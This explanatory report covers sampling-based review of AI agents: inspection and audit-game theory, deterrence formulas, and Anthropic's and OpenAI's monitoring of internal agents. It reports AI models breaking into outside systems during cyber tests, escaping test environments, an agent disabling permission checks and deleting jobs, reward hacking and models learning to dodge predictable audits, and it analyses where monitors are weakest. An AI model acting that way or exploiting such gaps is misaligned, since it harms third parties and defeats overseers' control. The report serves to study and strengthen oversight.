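A single day's sample would reveal only a very large rise. If reviewers find nothing malign in 1,000 random routine actions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about 3,000 malign actions a day among 1,000,000. Under the even plan, about 9,900 clean routine reviews would lower that limit to about 300. The weighted plan catches 45 times as many malign actions when half of them are high-impact, but its upper limit for the routine stream is about ten times higher.

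The organisation can make up for this by combining samples from several days. If reviewers found nothing malign for 30 days, the limit would fall to an average of about 100 malign routine actions a day. A short attack could still far exceed that number on a few days without raising the month's average above the limit.

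## How should reviews be spread when the attacker knows the rules?

An attacker who knows the sampling rates can work out which stream offers the higher expected gain. Suppose a malign action in the running example is worth 1 to the attacker if it is routine and 20 if it is high-impact, and a review stops the action but has no other consequence for the attacker. Under the weighted plan, reviewers read 90% of high-impact actions and 0.1% of routine ones. A high-impact attempt is then worth 2 on average, because it has a 10% chance of succeeding, and a routine attempt is worth about 1. The attacker will choose the high-impact stream even though reviewers read most of it.

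If the organisation reads every high-impact action, the attacker will move to routine actions. Risk scores don't predict this move, because they reflect where attackers acted under earlier review rates. Game theory can help the organisation choose review rates that allow for the attacker's response.

### Inspection games

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the first models of this problem to Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, who wanted to know how the United States and the Soviet Union could each check that the other kept to arms control agreements. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's version, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other side, which can count the visits, breaks the rules at most once.

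In the smallest case, the inspector can visit once in two days. Suppose the inspector gains 1 from catching a violation and loses 1 from missing one, and the violator's gains and losses are the reverse. The inspector does best by visiting on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. A violator who cheats on the first day then escapes two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. A violator who waits has a 1/3 chance of seeing the inspector visit that day, after which cheating is safe, and can otherwise stay honest and gain nothing, so waiting also yields an average of 1/3.

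The inspector favours the second day because, after a visit on the first, the violator knows that no more will follow. A daily review budget has the same weakness if reviewers use it up by mid-afternoon and an attacker can tell. Sampling from the complete log at the end of the day avoids this, but by then it is too late to stop any of the actions.

Maschler later studied an inspector who can commit to a random strategy in advance. This commitment helps the inspector because the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that limited resources also make it natural to include false alarms and missed violations in the model. Researchers have since applied inspection games to taxes, fare evasion and pollution, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir wrote a survey of the field.

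Most recent models of auditing are *Stackelberg games*, in which the defender commits to random audit rates and the attacker learns them before picking the best target. The attacker knows the odds but not which items will be drawn. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, point out that a plan designed this way doesn't need to be kept secret, just as a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works.

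### Why the best rates leave the attacker indifferent

Here is what the attacker can expect from one attempt under different plans, if capture only foils the attempt:

| Plan | Routine reviews | High-impact reviews | Value of a routine attempt | Value of a high-impact attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Even | about 9,901 | about 99 | 0.99 | 19.8 |
| Weighted | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.999 | 2 |
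| High-impact first | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Equalised | about 500 | about 9,500 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |

The attacker takes the better of the two options, so the organisation wants to make the better one as poor as possible. Under the weighted plan, it could move some reviews from the routine stream, which the attacker is avoiding, to the high-impact stream. It can keep improving the plan in this way until both streams are equally attractive. With p_R and p_H as the two sampling rates, that happens when:

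1 − p_R = 20(1 − p_H)

Together with the budget of 10,000 reviews, this gives a rate of 0.05% for routine actions and 95% for high-impact ones.

A stream should get no reviews if attacking it would be worth less than this common level even without them. If an attack on the help pages were worth only 0.1, no attacker who knew the review rates would choose it. Blocki and colleagues prove more generally that, in the best solution, every target is either exactly as attractive as the one under attack or gets no audits.

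The equalised plan is the best available, but it is still a poor one. The first 9,500 reviews reduce the attacker's expected gain from 20 to 1, and the other 500 reduce it only to 0.9995. The routine stream is so big that using all 10,000 reviews there would stop only 1% of its attacks.

### When capture costs the attacker something

Capture can also mean losing a job, an account or a prison-free future. If an undetected attack is worth g, capture costs c and the chance of capture is p, the attacker expects:

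(1 − p)g − pc

This is zero or less when:

p ≥ g / (g + c)

Suppose an attacker who is caught loses 1,000. Deterring attacks then requires reviewing 1/1,001 of routine actions, or about 999 a day, and 20/1,020 of high-impact ones, or about 196 a day. The total of 1,195 is about an eighth of the budget, whereas with no penalty for being caught, the whole budget achieved almost nothing in the routine stream. All 10,000 reviews would deter attacks in both streams as long as the penalty was at least about 116.

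Here p is the chance that an attack is both selected for review and caught, so at 50% sensitivity the organisation needs about 2,390 reviews instead of 1,195. If reviewers read the log only after the harm is done, the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, and the condition becomes p ≥ g/c. This makes almost no difference when c is 1,000. If the attacker loses nothing by being caught, reviews after the fact don't discourage attacks at all.

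The low review rates are dangerous if the attacker turns out not to care about being caught. An attacker who continues until caught will complete, on average, 1,000 routine attacks at a review rate of 1/1,001, or 50 high-impact attacks at a rate of 20/1,020.

### Models built for hospitals

Hospitals have to give staff wide access to patient records, because a doctor in an emergency can't wait for permission. They then audit the access log for staff who looked up a neighbour or a celebrity. Much of the research on audit games uses this setting.

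In Blocki and colleagues' 2013 model, the hospital chooses its punishment as well as its audit rates. According to the formula above, it could deter everyone with very few audits by making the punishment severe enough. The model therefore counts punishment as a loss to the hospital, whether or not it catches anyone, since fear of harsh penalties can make staff less productive. Choosing the punishment and audit rates together is mathematically awkward because they are multiplied in the attacker's payoff, but the researchers found an efficient method that gets as close to the best solution as the user wants.

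That model has a single auditor who can check one target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as a manager who audits only direct reports. These restrictions can prevent the hospital from equalising its rates. If an AI company let only five people read agents' salary payments, and each could do 48 ten-minute reviews a day, the company could review at most 240 payments a day, whatever rate the formula gave.

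Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, worked with Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff accessed records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. They modelled seven types of alert, such as those for an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname or address. Together, these types produced about 420 alerts a day. The auditor doesn't know in advance how many alerts of each type will arrive, so the method sets a maximum number of audits for each type and a random order for working through them.

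Auditing 90 alerts a day, fewer than a quarter of the total, was enough for the method to deter every potential attacker in the model. Always starting with the most damaging type of alert did very badly, because attackers could predict which types the auditor would reach last, if at all, and choose those.

However, the attackers and their motives were simulated. The researchers admit that they chose the payoffs ad hoc, and they didn't test how much the results depended on them. The figure of 90 audits is therefore not an estimate of how many Vanderbilt would need to deter its staff.

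### Warning people before they act

Organisations that can't review requests at the deterrent rate may still be able to stop many attacks with warnings. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the hospital's system sometimes responds to a suspicious request by warning that the access may be investigated and asking whether the user wants to continue.

In the paper's example of a shared surname, an attacker gains 400 from opening a record undetected and loses 2,000 if audited. Deterring the attacker requires an audit rate of 400/2,400, or one in six, but suppose the hospital has capacity to audit only one in ten requests. Without warnings, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 90% of the time. The hospital could show the warning for 60% of these requests and audit only those. Each warned request then has a one-in-six chance of an audit, which is just enough to make the attacker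 give up. The attacker succeeds only when no warning appears, which is 40% of the time, and the hospital does no more audits than before.

An attacker might respond by giving up after every warning and trying again until none appears. Yan and colleagues keep a small part of the budget for investigating repeated requests, arguing that giving up has already drawn attention to the attacker. They also use the budget more slowly late in the day, when an attacker might expect it to have run out.

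They tested the method on alerts from 10.75 million record accesses. Compared with the best strategy without warnings, it improved the auditor's expected result by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day and by 77% with 70. Those gains are from the setting with the smallest penalty for scaring off an honest user. The penalty matters because 18.6% of users who saw a warning in the hospital's existing system gave up, and nearly all of them presumably had a legitimate reason to look.

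### Too few audits for too many cheats

The models so far assume that an attacker who is exactly indifferent between options will choose the one that suits the defender. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead assumes that whenever several outcomes are possible, the worst one for the defender occurs. The defender in that paper is an agency, and the "agents" are people who claim benefits or credit.

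In one of their examples, half the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4. If p is the audit rate, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p, which falls below the honest payment of 1 when p passes 25%. At exactly 25%, all the claimants entitled to 1 might still lie, and the agency's payoff would be 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. It is therefore worth auditing a little more than the formula requires, especially since nobody knows the attacker's payoffs exactly.

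A fixed budget creates another problem, because the audit rate falls as more people lie. Suppose this agency has 1,000 claimants and can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the larger payment and the agency audits 40% of them, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone lies, all 1,000 claim it and the rate drops to 20%, which is too low to make anyone stop. Das and colleagues show that universal lying remains possible at any budget up to a threshold, here 250 audits, however the agency allocates them.

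Malign actions in the running example are too rare to dilute the audits this way, but harmless ones could. If an attacker made agents take 3,000,000 routine actions a day instead of 1,000,000, then 999 reviews would give only a third of the sampling rate that deterrence requires. Fixing the sampling rate instead of the number of reviews solves this, but the organisation then has to pay for more reviews.

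### Will the auditor keep auditing?

A defender who commits to a review rate must keep reviewing harmless actions after the attackers have given up. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse an auditor who gains reward for each catch and loses some for each audit, so the auditor audits only when it is worthwhile.

If each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and each catch raises it by 10, the auditor breaks even when one item in ten is malign. When misbehaviour falls below that rate, the auditor stops checking and misbehaviour rises again. The equilibrium rate of misbehaviour therefore depends only on the auditor's payoffs. A bigger penalty for the offender doesn't reduce that rate, but lets the auditor check less often.

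At the base rate in the running example, an auditor rewarded this way would do reviews only if a catch were worth at least about 50,000 times the cost of a review. An organisation that wants to deter rare attacks therefore has to pay for reviews whether or not the auditor finds an attack.

### What if the payoffs are wrong?

The plan can fail if the organisation underestimates the attacker's gain. If a routine attack is worth 10 instead of 1, and the attacker still loses 1,000 if caught, deterrence takes about 9,900 routine reviews a day instead of 999. An organisation that kept to 999 would leave the attacker an expected gain of about 9 from each attempt, compared with 10 if there were no reviews.

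Attackers also differ in how much they stand to lose if caught. The organisation has to base its review rate on the attacker with the least to lose whom it still hopes to deter, and no rate below 100% deters someone with nothing to lose.

The models also assume that attackers calculate correctly, which Yan and colleagues name as a limitation in both of their papers. An overconfident attacker may go ahead at a review rate that should deter them, while a nervous one may give up at a much lower rate.

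### Do audit threats change what people do?

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known field test, an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half the recipients would be audited.

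Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that the authority could learn about only from them. Letters announcing that an audit was certain had more effect than those announcing a 50% chance. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks had reported, where there was already almost no evasion.

This is good evidence that audits deter ordinary people, because the authority assigned both the audits and the letters at random. But even the weaker letter warned of a 50% chance of an audit, so the experiment can't show whether a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic loss would deter people equally well, as the formula implies. Ordinary taxpayers may also respond to a letter more readily than a professional thief would.

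### Can an AI agent be deterred?

An AI model has more to lose than any human fraudster in one respect, because a company that catches one copy in a malign action can retrain or withdraw every copy. Each copy's attempts also add to the risk that one is caught. If all 20 daily malign actions in the running example came from copies of one model, perfect reviewers following the even plan would have a 94% chance of catching at least one within two weeks. A model that knew this and cared about its copies' future would have a strong reason to avoid malign actions.

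Each part of that argument can fail. A model that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to avoid later retraining. One that expects its developer to replace it next month loses little by being caught. If an outsider injected the instructions, the outsider chooses whether to attack and risks only a failed attempt. In these cases c is close to zero, and reviewers would have to catch nearly every attack to deter the attacker.

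An attacker may also need to succeed only once. Suppose a model could copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control, and valued that as highly as everything it would lose if caught. Then g equals c, and the organisation would need at least a 50% chance of catching the attempt.

Even a model that cares about consequences has to work out what they are. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment where language models chose between honest and distorted reports of the factors behind their answers. When researchers listed the expected payoff of each choice, the models almost always took the best one. They were honest if the chance of an audit didn't depend on what they reported, and left factors out if that helped them avoid an audit. When the models got only a description of the audit rule, they chose honesty much less often, even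 under the rule that made it the best choice. Announcing an audit rate may therefore do little unless the announcement also explains the consequences. However, choosing from a short menu with stated payoffs is very different from deciding to sabotage a company.

Audits can also be used during training. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" if the training signal makes it more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A penalty during training can therefore work on a model that never thinks about being caught. But the penalty can also teach the model to recognise when checks are likely. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny.

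However, trained models don't seem to respond to audits as the deterrence formula predicts. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to score well with an automated grader that the models could exploit. On a random share of answers, the system used a more reliable score and penalized the model for the amount by which the grader had overscored it. By the deterrence formula, a 2% chance of a penalty of 10 should work as well as a 20% chance of a penalty of 1. Instead, frequent mild audits worked better, and rare severe ones were hardly better than none. One likely reason is that rare, large penalties give a very noisy training signal. If so, combining a tiny sampling rate with a huge penalty, the plan that needs the fewest reviews to deter a calculating attacker, may be a bad way to train a model.

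Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits of answers that a fixed rule marked as suspicious. Both methods worked equally well per audit, but under the fixed rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The researchers call this a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate.

### Uniform and targeted audits of a team

Audits can also fail to change how a group of agents behaves, even when honesty would bring the group as a whole the most reward. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) simulated teams of 64 simple agents that shared a reward for every completed task. Any agent that saw an unsafe task could stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then lost the reward. After the agents had learned to stay silent, the researchers continued training them with audits that penalized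 silent agents.

They counted a team as recovered if it completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones:

| Audits | Teams recovered, basic budget | Unsafe tasks completed, basic budget | Teams recovered, eight times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 of 48 | 99.95% | 41 of 48 |
| Targeted | 9 of 48 | 51% | 44 of 48 |

A report stops every task that the reporting agent can see, so an agent learns to report only if its expected fine outweighs all of those lost rewards. Uniform audits at the basic budget spread the fines so thinly that almost no agent met this condition. Targeted audits left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents unaudited and concentrated on the rest. Once the audited agents began to report, the tasks they could see no longer earned rewards, so the other agents had less to gain from silence. On a new set of 24 simulated teams, with the same budget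 and total expected fines, targeted audits again produced more recoveries, with 22 in 192 runs compared with none under uniform audits.

These agents had to unlearn a shared habit and weren't choosing the least guarded place to act, so this task differs from making every stream equally unattractive to a single attacker. Even so, most teams with targeted audits failed to recover at the basic budget, and with eight times as many audits it hardly mattered how the auditor distributed them.

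The targeted plan also required the auditor to know which situations were unsafe and which agents could see each task, which a real auditor might not know. When the researchers gave the auditor wrong information about which agents could see a tenth of the tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that teams completed rose from 51% to 66%. The agents were small networks facing eight recurring situations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team of language models would respond the same way.

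## How much of their agents' activity do AI companies review, and what has it missed?

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI models to monitor their internal agents, and they seem to be the only developers that have published how much those monitors check. OpenAI's monitor covers nearly everything its internal coding agents do. Anthropic checks all of some streams of activity and as little as 0.02% of others. In 2026 it discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems months earlier without anyone noticing.

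### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the rates in a table. There are two monitors. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the agent's model wrote. The other runs on the newer Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which in an agent's work usually contains the earlier steps of the task.

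| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

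Both monitors work offline, checking records after the agent has acted. A second stage filters out false alarms, leaving about 50 trajectories a week, which Anthropic's researchers read by hand.

This plan samples riskier traffic at higher rates. By the detection formula, the chance of sampling at least one malign item reaches 95% when there are 11 in the stream sampled at 25%, or about 1,500 in the stream sampled at 0.2%. The 0.02% rate could serve as a minimum random sampling rate for all traffic, but if Anthropic applies it inconsistently, some traffic may have no chance of being selected.

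The rates understate how much the second monitor reads. According to the commentary, about half of all text from common agent software passes through it, probably because each sampled call's prompt includes the earlier steps. If a trajectory contains five impactful calls and the monitor samples each with a probability of 25%, it has a 76% chance of reading at least one of them. It would still miss anything the agent did after the last sampled call.

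The figure of 50 trajectories a week is harder to interpret. Without knowing how many trajectories the monitors flagged, or the total, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers read every alert that deserved human review or only as many as they had time for.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems without permission.

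Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that each gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which it had to retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

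The earliest of these three incidents took place in April, about three months before the search. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

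The original 141,000 transcripts didn't include the fourth incident, so reading them more carefully could not have revealed it. Anthropic discovered it only because an outsider had asked for the records.

Random sampling would have done poorly even on the transcripts that the first search included. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and reaching a 95% chance would have required sampling about 55,000 transcripts.

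A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute was a much easier case for sampling. According to the commentary, the institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several models that had deliberately been given internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. A random sample of 30 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those ten. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

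### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of agents that work for other agents, and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others of similar or greater severity.

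People could not have done this, because at ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would keep about 800 people busy for a year. If a company has kept the records, AI reviewers can now search back through its whole archive. No auditor of bank payments in the 1990s could have done that with comparable care.

Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. If the true chance was 50%, the search would have missed a single further incident half the time, but it would have missed all of five further incidents only 3% of the time. Like a clean sample, the search is therefore stronger evidence against many more break-ins than against one or two.

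This calculation also assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to recognise as known ones. Anthropic knew what the four known incidents looked like when it ran the wider search, and an incident of a different kind could be harder to find. The first scan dropped any transcript without signs of internet access, which suited a search for outside break-ins, but an agent that quietly weakened one of Anthropic's own programs might leave no such signs.

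### When reviewers accept the agent's own account

According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the stream checked at 0.2%. The low rate may well be why they were missed, but that depends on what the monitor samples. If it picks whole runs, it had only a 1.4% chance of picking any of the seven runs involved. If it picks single calls, the chance is much higher, because each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A model that made 1,000 calls after starting an attack would have had an 86% chance of having at least one checked.

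The monitor would then have had to recognise the attack, and Anthropic found that this can fail too. It ran the incidents through new offline monitors designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness from a model's written reasoning. They caught all but the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Raising the sampling rate from 0.2% to 100% would not have helped with an attack like this.

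People had made much the same mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had examined the transcripts more thoroughly. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

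In another test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Reviewers usually need context to judge an action, but here much of the context came from the agent under review. A company could have one monitor read the full record and another read only the actions and their results, then look closely at where they disagree.

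Reading a single transcript can also make a model seem safer than it is. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

Other monitors did better. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so this result is weaker evidence of how they would handle the next incident than a test on unfamiliar behaviour would be. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the monitor for Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. The tests had deliberately run without the cyber safeguards that come with released models.

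Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks from which a model learns. During a freeze of about a month in the spring, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automatic flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

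### The deleted jobs

In one failure described in the commentary, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitoring did not cover it. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster, which is how people found out.

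Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake. The company can't confirm this because there is no record to check. Either deliberate sabotage or a misread list of jobs could have removed the same jobs from the cluster.

The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters when it published the report. People notice a mistake as visible as a mass deletion without monitoring, but they would not have noticed a file being copied, so the incidents found this way are probably unrepresentative of unmonitored activity.

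In a larger gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 workers at outside suppliers who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. This gap involved people's use of models, not agents' actions, but it shows that a single setting can remove both a safeguard and the evidence that it is missing.

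In this case Anthropic could review past activity because it had kept transcripts of some of the roughly 133 million exchanges. It ran an AI classifier over those transcripts. The classifier flagged 62, excluding authorised safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. But it had no transcripts of the agent that deleted the jobs, so it could not search that agent's activity later.

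### Does a clean record show that a model is safe?

Anthropic uses its monitoring partly to argue that its models have no hidden, lasting harmful goals. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) argues that the company would have expected to see warning signs if earlier models had been consistently pursuing such goals. The update also reports errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and calls this standard of rigour too low for more capable future models.

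In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that Anthropic would notice. The company did not spot three real break-ins until events at OpenAI led it to look. The January incident strengthens this objection because it happened before Anthropic made its argument in April, and nobody at the company knew about it for another four months.

The objection is strong against the claim that Anthropic would notice any single serious act, but weaker against the narrower claim about consistent goals. Suppose a model produced a million items in the stream sampled at 0.2%, and misbehaved in one of every 1,000. The sample would contain two bad items on average, and would have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the model misbehaved only ten times in the million items, that chance would fall to 2%. Sampling can therefore support a claim that bad behaviour isn't widespread, if the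 monitor recognises it, but reveals very little about behaviour that depends on rare circumstances.

The incidents also did not show a model with a hidden plan. Anthropic found that the models stayed focused on their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to conceal what they had done. This makes the delay in finding the incidents more worrying in one respect, because concealed actions would have been harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges in its April report that a model could decide it must not be caught and act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months, but considered this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6.

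### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic admitted on 31 August that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but had generally "only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact."

Anthropic then expanded offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. For evaluations, it also added a classifier that checks in real time for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk training, modified to avoid teaching the model to evade it. Some of the riskiest training environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

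These changes matter because offline sampling can't undo a break-in. Even if the monitor had flagged the Mythos 5 run the following day, the malicious package would already have reached 15 systems. But the classifier has to decide much faster than an offline reviewer, and a false alarm means losing a whole test run.

Anthropic also ran automatic monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test environments to reach resources it wasn't supposed to. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

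### OpenAI's near-complete monitoring

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor had checked tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity.

If the total was 20 million, the moderate alerts came to one trajectory in 20,000, few enough for people to read every one. At such high coverage, chance differences in which trajectories are sampled hardly matter. The figures don't show how many malign trajectories the monitor wrongly classified as harmless. The lack of top-level alerts could mean that there were no severe cases, or that severe cases looked ordinary step by step, the problem OpenAI had in July with its long-running model.

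The remaining 0.1% would amount to about 20,000 of 20 million trajectories if it was spread evenly. A random gap of that size would matter little, but the deleted jobs at Anthropic suggest that gaps aren't random, because unusual ways of running agents are more likely to bypass both the monitor and other safeguards.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered 75% to 94% of activity by its internal agents using GPT-5.5 or equally strong models. METR also found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed, though METR has not evaluated the fixes. The 99.9% figure doesn't contradict this estimate, since it dates from March and covers only coding traffic, but its readers could easily have overestimated how much of all agent activity OpenAI was checking.

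OpenAI has since put more emphasis on containment. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

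A faster stop limits the damage only after someone has noticed a problem. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for weeks to months, so a faster stop would have made no difference without faster detection. Cutting off internet access does help in such cases, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

### What the published figures leave out

Neither company has published enough for an outsider to work out what share of malign actions a person would review. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, which its staff create for testing, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters and reach human review.

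A monitor's detection rate could be much higher than that of the whole review process. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the synthetic attacks it checks, the filter for false alarms keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the rest. If the monitor checks everything, the process catches 65% of the attacks. If it checks only a quarter of the stream, and each attack consists of one action, the process catches 16%. Reporting only the monitor's 90% would then overstate the process's effectiveness more than fivefold.

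Three days after publishing its April report, Anthropic made a related correction, clarifying that testers who had tried to defeat its monitoring of training had attacked one key component, not the full system.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. Employees probably notice the obvious problems rather than a representative sample, so this result isn't strong evidence of how much the monitor catches overall. If 20 of 100 bad trajectories are obvious and employees report only those, a monitor that catches all 20 and ten of the 80 subtle ones gets a perfect score on this test, but its true sensitivity is 30%. Examiners in the tax authority's pilot found different problems in the same returns, which illustrates why agreement with one group of reviewers isn't enough.

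Some secrecy is reasonable. According to the commentary, Anthropic left its monitoring system's specific weaknesses out of the public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. But publishing the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reader would not reveal how to get past the monitor.

### Other developers and outside checks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Google and Meta don't seem to have published sampling rates or alert counts comparable to those above. Outsiders therefore can't compare their practice with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though the lack of published figures doesn't mean that they check less.

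Outsiders can test a company's figures only if they get access. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether a set of transcripts is missing.

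METR's investigation of the four break-ins has broader terms. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees can share confidential information with it. The first phase lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

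## How should a fixed review budget be divided?

An AI model can check every action in the running example for about $2,800 a day. The organisation is therefore less likely to run short of money than of reviewers' attention, time for agents to wait, or permission to read confidential records.

The auditing price comes from *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests actions that are safe or unsafe depending on what happened earlier. For example, sending a draft campaign to an outside marketing platform is routine unless the draft contains the company's internal prices. The test includes 100 such violations. An AI auditor that saw only the final action detected 9% of them. When it also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals, it detected 96%, at about $0.0028 per action.

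At that price, checking only the 10,000 high-impact actions would cost $28 a day. Cheaper checks save little and miss nearly all of these violations:

| Check | Cost for 1,010,000 actions | Typical delay per action | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the earlier steps | under $101 | 0.03 seconds | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, a content filter | about $200 | 0.10 seconds | 100% |
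| GuardAgent, an AI agent that checks other agents | about $3,200 | 0.51 seconds | 39% |
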